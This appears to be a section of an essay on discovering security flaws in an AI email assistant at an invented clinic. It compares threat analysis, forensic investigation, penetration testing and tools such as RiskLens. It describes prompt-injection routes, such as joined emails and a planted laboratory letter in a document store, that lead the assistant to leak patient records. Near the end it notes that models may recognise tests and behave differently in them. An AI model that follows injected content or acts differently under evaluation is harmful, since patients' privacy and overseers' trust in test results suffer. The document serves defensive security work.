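The analysts predicted that an outsider could get a patient's results by email. They listed this case first and wrote down the address rule that would prevent it. They didn't foresee that the mail software would join two people's emails because the subject lines matched. Their diagram showed mail flowing to the model, but not which emails reached it together.

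A penetration test before the leak would probably have missed this too. The tester planned to send each hostile email in a separate conversation to keep the attempts independent, which would have kept the two correspondents apart. The open phase might have revealed the fault if the tester had thought to try a shared subject line. The investigators found it in days because they had a harmful run to examine.

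But the investigators followed only the route that the stranger's email had taken. The clinic then added a filter for email text, which left attached laboratory letters unchecked until the penetration test exposed the gap. The tester worked on a copy with invented patients, so he or she couldn't tell whether anyone had already planted a letter in the real document store. The clinic therefore needs a second, smaller investigation after the test, in which staff search the store for letters from unverified senders and check every run that retrieved one.

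Even then, nobody at the clinic knows whether someone tampered with the model's training data or how many patients share an address with a relative.

Use-case analysis, the cheapest method, had already produced what turned out to be the most important repair, the address rule. It would have stopped both Tuesday's leak and the stored-letter attack. But the analysts had only an argument for the rule, which is easier for a manager to put off than a patient's leaked results or a tester's recording of six leaks.

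### Several discovery techniques on the same software

The clinic is invented, so it can't show how much the findings of different methods overlap in practice. There is better evidence from ordinary medical software. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, examined three electronic health record systems, called OpenEMR, Tolven eCHR and PatientOS. They compared four techniques:

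- **Exploratory manual testing**, in which a tester improvises attacks.
- **Systematic manual testing**, in which a tester works through written test cases.
- **Automated penetration testing**, in which a tool attacks the running program.
- **Static analysis**, in which a tool scans the source code for suspicious patterns.

No technique found every type of vulnerability, and the techniques mostly found different vulnerabilities. Systematic manual testing found the most design flaws, such as a missing login check, and static analysis found the most coding errors. The clinic's unrestricted sending tool is a design flaw that a code scanner might well miss, because the code does what the developer intended.

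The number of vulnerabilities found varied a lot between systems. The automated attack tool found 710 in OpenEMR and 22 in Tolven, and it couldn't run on PatientOS, which isn't a web application. Six people spent a combined 30 hours on exploratory testing of OpenEMR and found 8 vulnerabilities. One person spent 15 hours on Tolven and found none.

*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. The work took four graduate students a combined 11 months full-time and 20 months part-time, and 62 students on a security course did the exploratory testing.

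| Technique | Vulnerabilities found | Found by no other technique | More severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic manual testing | 37 | 11 | 32 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 157 | 165 |
| Automated penetration testing | 23 | 13 | 17 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 822 | 142 |

Together, the four techniques found 1,033 different vulnerabilities, but only 30 of these (3%) were found by more than one technique. Only one, an error page that revealed details of the system, was found by all four. The many minor flaws from static analysis don't fully explain the low overlap, since at most 27 of the 329 more severe vulnerabilities were found by more than one technique.

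The two studies differ on speed. Automated penetration testing was the fastest technique for Austin and colleagues, who found 71 vulnerabilities an hour on OpenEMR, and the slowest for the students in the later study, who found 0.55 an hour. Elder and colleagues suspect that much of the gap comes from how vulnerabilities were counted. Their own attack tools raised 787 correct alerts for 23 distinct vulnerabilities, while Austin and colleagues seem to have counted nearly every correct alert as a vulnerability. Elder and colleagues can't confirm this because the counting rules for the earlier study weren't published.

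Vulnerabilities are even harder to count in language models. If 40 differently worded emails all make an assistant leak a file, a tester could report 40 vulnerabilities or one. I would count one for each repair the owner needs to make, because otherwise a testing company can make its report as long as it likes by rewording the same attack.

Neither study had a complete list of the vulnerabilities present, so we can't tell from the low overlap how many all four techniques missed. They probably missed every vulnerability from outdated third-party components. Elder and colleagues left out the tools that check for these, and none of the four techniques found any. Microsoft's red team found a vulnerability of this type in its video product.

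These studies examined conventional software, and all four techniques work on finished code or a running program, so the results are only indirect evidence about use-case analysis, forensic investigation and penetration testing of an AI system. I expect little overlap among the flaws those three methods find as well, since analysts work from a design, investigators from a past event and testers from a running copy. A direct test would give separate teams the same AI agent, with its design documents, several months of logs and an isolated copy, and count the distinct flaws they found by rules fixed beforehand. The agent would also need deliberately planted flaws, so that the teams' findings could be checked against a known list, which both studies lacked.

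### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Even without an answer key, the overlap between two searches can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. The clinic's two teams used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate that 21 threats remained undiscovered. The second team found 15 threats, including 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all threats, the total is 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. The teams found 29 different threats between them, which leaves 21. The estimate is fragile because the numbers are so small. An overlap of 7 threats instead of 6 would lower it to about 15, and an overlap of 5 would raise it to 30.

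A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the second team is equally likely to find a threat whether or not the first team found it. This is false when the teams search in similar ways. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study of a system that reads customers' emails gives an extreme case. Two of the three methods they tried, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, each identified 4 of the 9 risks that applied, and they were the same 4. The formula gives 4 × 4 / 4 = 4 risks in total, which implies that none remained, but both methods had missed 5, including the excessive permissions that matter most to the clinic.

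The same researchers applied both methods, which may have increased the agreement. But two separate teams might also agree more if they had the same training and used the same catalogue, and so might two testers who use the same language model to generate their attacks.

The estimate fails in the opposite direction when each search can see only certain kinds of flaw. In Elder and colleagues' data, static analysis found 823 vulnerabilities, the other three techniques together found 211, and the two groups had 1 in common. The formula gives

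823 × 211 / 1 = 173,653.

That would be one vulnerability for every 23 lines of code, which is hard to believe. A code scanner and a person testing by hand rarely find the same flaws, however many there are, so the overlap between their findings is almost no help in estimating the total.

A small overlap between two teams doing the same kind of analysis suggests that many threats remain, but between analysts and penetration testers it may only show that they find different flaws and that the clinic was right to hire both. The clinic should therefore use the formula to estimate how many flaws are left only when the teams use the same method and don't talk to each other, and it should treat the result as a rough minimum.

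### How a finding passes from one method to the next

The methods are most useful when each starts from what the others found. Tuesday's leak began when a stranger's email happened to have the same subject line as a patient's. If the analysts recorded this as "a stranger writes under the subject 'Blood test'", the clinic would guard only against that coincidence. "The assistant leaks data" would be too vague to test. A better misuse case is that the software gives the model text from two people who aren't entitled to each other's information. This covers the joined emails, a patient's message with a relative's forwarded underneath, and a laboratory report about two patients.

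The misuse case then becomes a test. The tester emails the copy as two invented patients, using the same subject line, and counts the attack as successful if either patient receives anything from the other's record. The clinic keeps this test and reruns it whenever the model or the mail software changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for outside audits of AI companies, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

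A successful test in turn shows what the clinic should log. The stored letter caused harm days after it arrived, when an innocent patient asked a question. An investigator who had only the emails from the day of the question would find no attacker in them. The log therefore has to record which documents each search retrieved, who supplied each one and when. Staff can also use this record to count how often outsiders send suspicious letters, and the analysts can use that count to rank their misuse cases.

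A tester who receives the analysts' list, however, will tend to look where they looked, and so will miss some of what they missed. The clinic can reduce this by having the tester work without the list on the first day of the open phase. This also makes agreement between the reports more meaningful, because a weakness is better supported when three people find it independently.

### Matching past incidents to new products

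An organisation that has had no incidents of its own can learn from incidents elsewhere. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that automates this. A user describes a new AI product, and the tool suggests past incidents that could recur in it, with invented scenarios, ratings of likelihood and harm, and possible safeguards. It draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and on 10,443 products from the website Product Hunt.

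The language model GPT-4o first describes every product and incident by the same eight attributes, such as the technology, the field of use and the type of user. RiskLens then scores each incident I for a product P:

score = σ(Σ βᵢmᵢ + β_text × similarity + b).

Here mᵢ is 1 if the product and the incident share attribute i and 0 if they don't, and "similarity" measures how alike the wording of their descriptions is. The weights β and the constant b come from training, for which GPT-4o rated the relevance of 50,000 pairs of products and incidents. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

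Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens's suggestions with those of a simpler program that used only the similarity of the descriptions. GPT-4o judged which suggestion was more relevant and was not told which program had made each one. It chose RiskLens's suggestion in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%), and in 128 of 150 (85.3%) for products from a later period. For example, for a digital wallet that stores receipts, the simpler program suggested a dispute over an image generator's training data, while RiskLens suggested an incident in which users of a chatbot could see other people's private conversations.

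Next, 21 students and researchers familiar with AI used RiskLens to assess a product. They pointed out that the eight attributes omitted considerations such as a country's laws and existing safeguards. Tang and colleagues added 13 attributes based on these comments, retrained the tool and changed the judging criteria to match. GPT-4o then preferred the retrained tool to the simpler program in 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4%). Because the criteria changed along with the tool, the rise from 86.2% to 91.4% doesn't show how much better the suggestions became.

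My main concern is that GPT-4o supplied the attributes, the training ratings and the verdicts, so the tool may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o rates highly. Tang and colleagues compared 50 of the verdicts with the opinion of one of the three researchers, who agreed with 86% of them. A second researcher verified the first one's choices. This is somewhat reassuring, but neither researcher was an outsider.

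After using RiskLens, the 21 participants rated their own risk assessments higher on all 11 measures. The study had no control group, and nobody else rated the assessments. An extra hour of thinking about the product might have had a similar effect, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the improvement to the tool alone.

The evaluation measures whether a suggestion looks relevant, not whether the suggested harm later occurs, which is what the clinic would want to know. The expanded version also counts a match in the deployment setting more than twice as much as a match in the way the system failed (0.839 against 0.356). With these weights, the tool could rank EchoLeak too low, even though it might be the most instructive incident for the clinic. EchoLeak happened in an office product, but it worked through an outsider's email, just as the clinic's misuse case does.

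RiskLens also inherits the gaps in public incident collections, which contain few mundane failures, such as replies sent to the wrong person. I would use it to add cases to an analyst's list, never to remove any. Even a poor match can be useful if analysts have to explain which safeguard would prevent the same thing from happening to them.

### How mature the methods are

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) divides AI risk management into identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance. It lists seven examples of identification methods: threat modelling, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws), expert consultation, forecasting, scenario planning, risk taxonomies and fishbone diagrams, which engineers use to trace a failure to its root causes.

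The clinic's three methods fall into different parts of this scheme. Threat modelling comes under identification, red teaming and STPA under analysis and evaluation, and incident reporting under governance. Forensic investigation has no entry of its own. The closest entries are incident reporting, which passes on what someone has already established, and the fishbone diagram, which researchers have so far only proposed for AI incidents. The lists are illustrative, so the omission may mean little. Still, the division could encourage an organisation to treat investigations as paperwork, even though they can reveal flaws that nobody had thought of, as the clinic's joined emails did.

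Bengio and colleagues call risk management for general-purpose AI "nascent" and caution that not every method will suit every developer. Companies have adopted some of the methods more widely than others. Several developers already use threat modelling, and Meta, for example, uses it to anticipate misuse of its models. Red teaming is also common, but researchers have questioned whether its results are reliable and reproducible. The results can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they make and whether the model has access to tools. Models have also become better at recognising tests and may behave differently in them, so a test that finds no problems is harder to interpret.

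Bengio and colleagues find little evidence of how well any of these methods work in practice, partly because organisations report and monitor too few incidents. The lack of evidence makes the methods hard to improve. Learning whether threat modelling prevents harm, for example, would require comparing incidents at companies that do it well and companies that don't, but the more careful companies may also notice and report more of their incidents.

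The *International AI Safety Report* appeared in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face intrusion. Investigations since then have described what can go wrong in much more detail, but they cover individual failures and can't show how many other failures a good analysis or test prevented.
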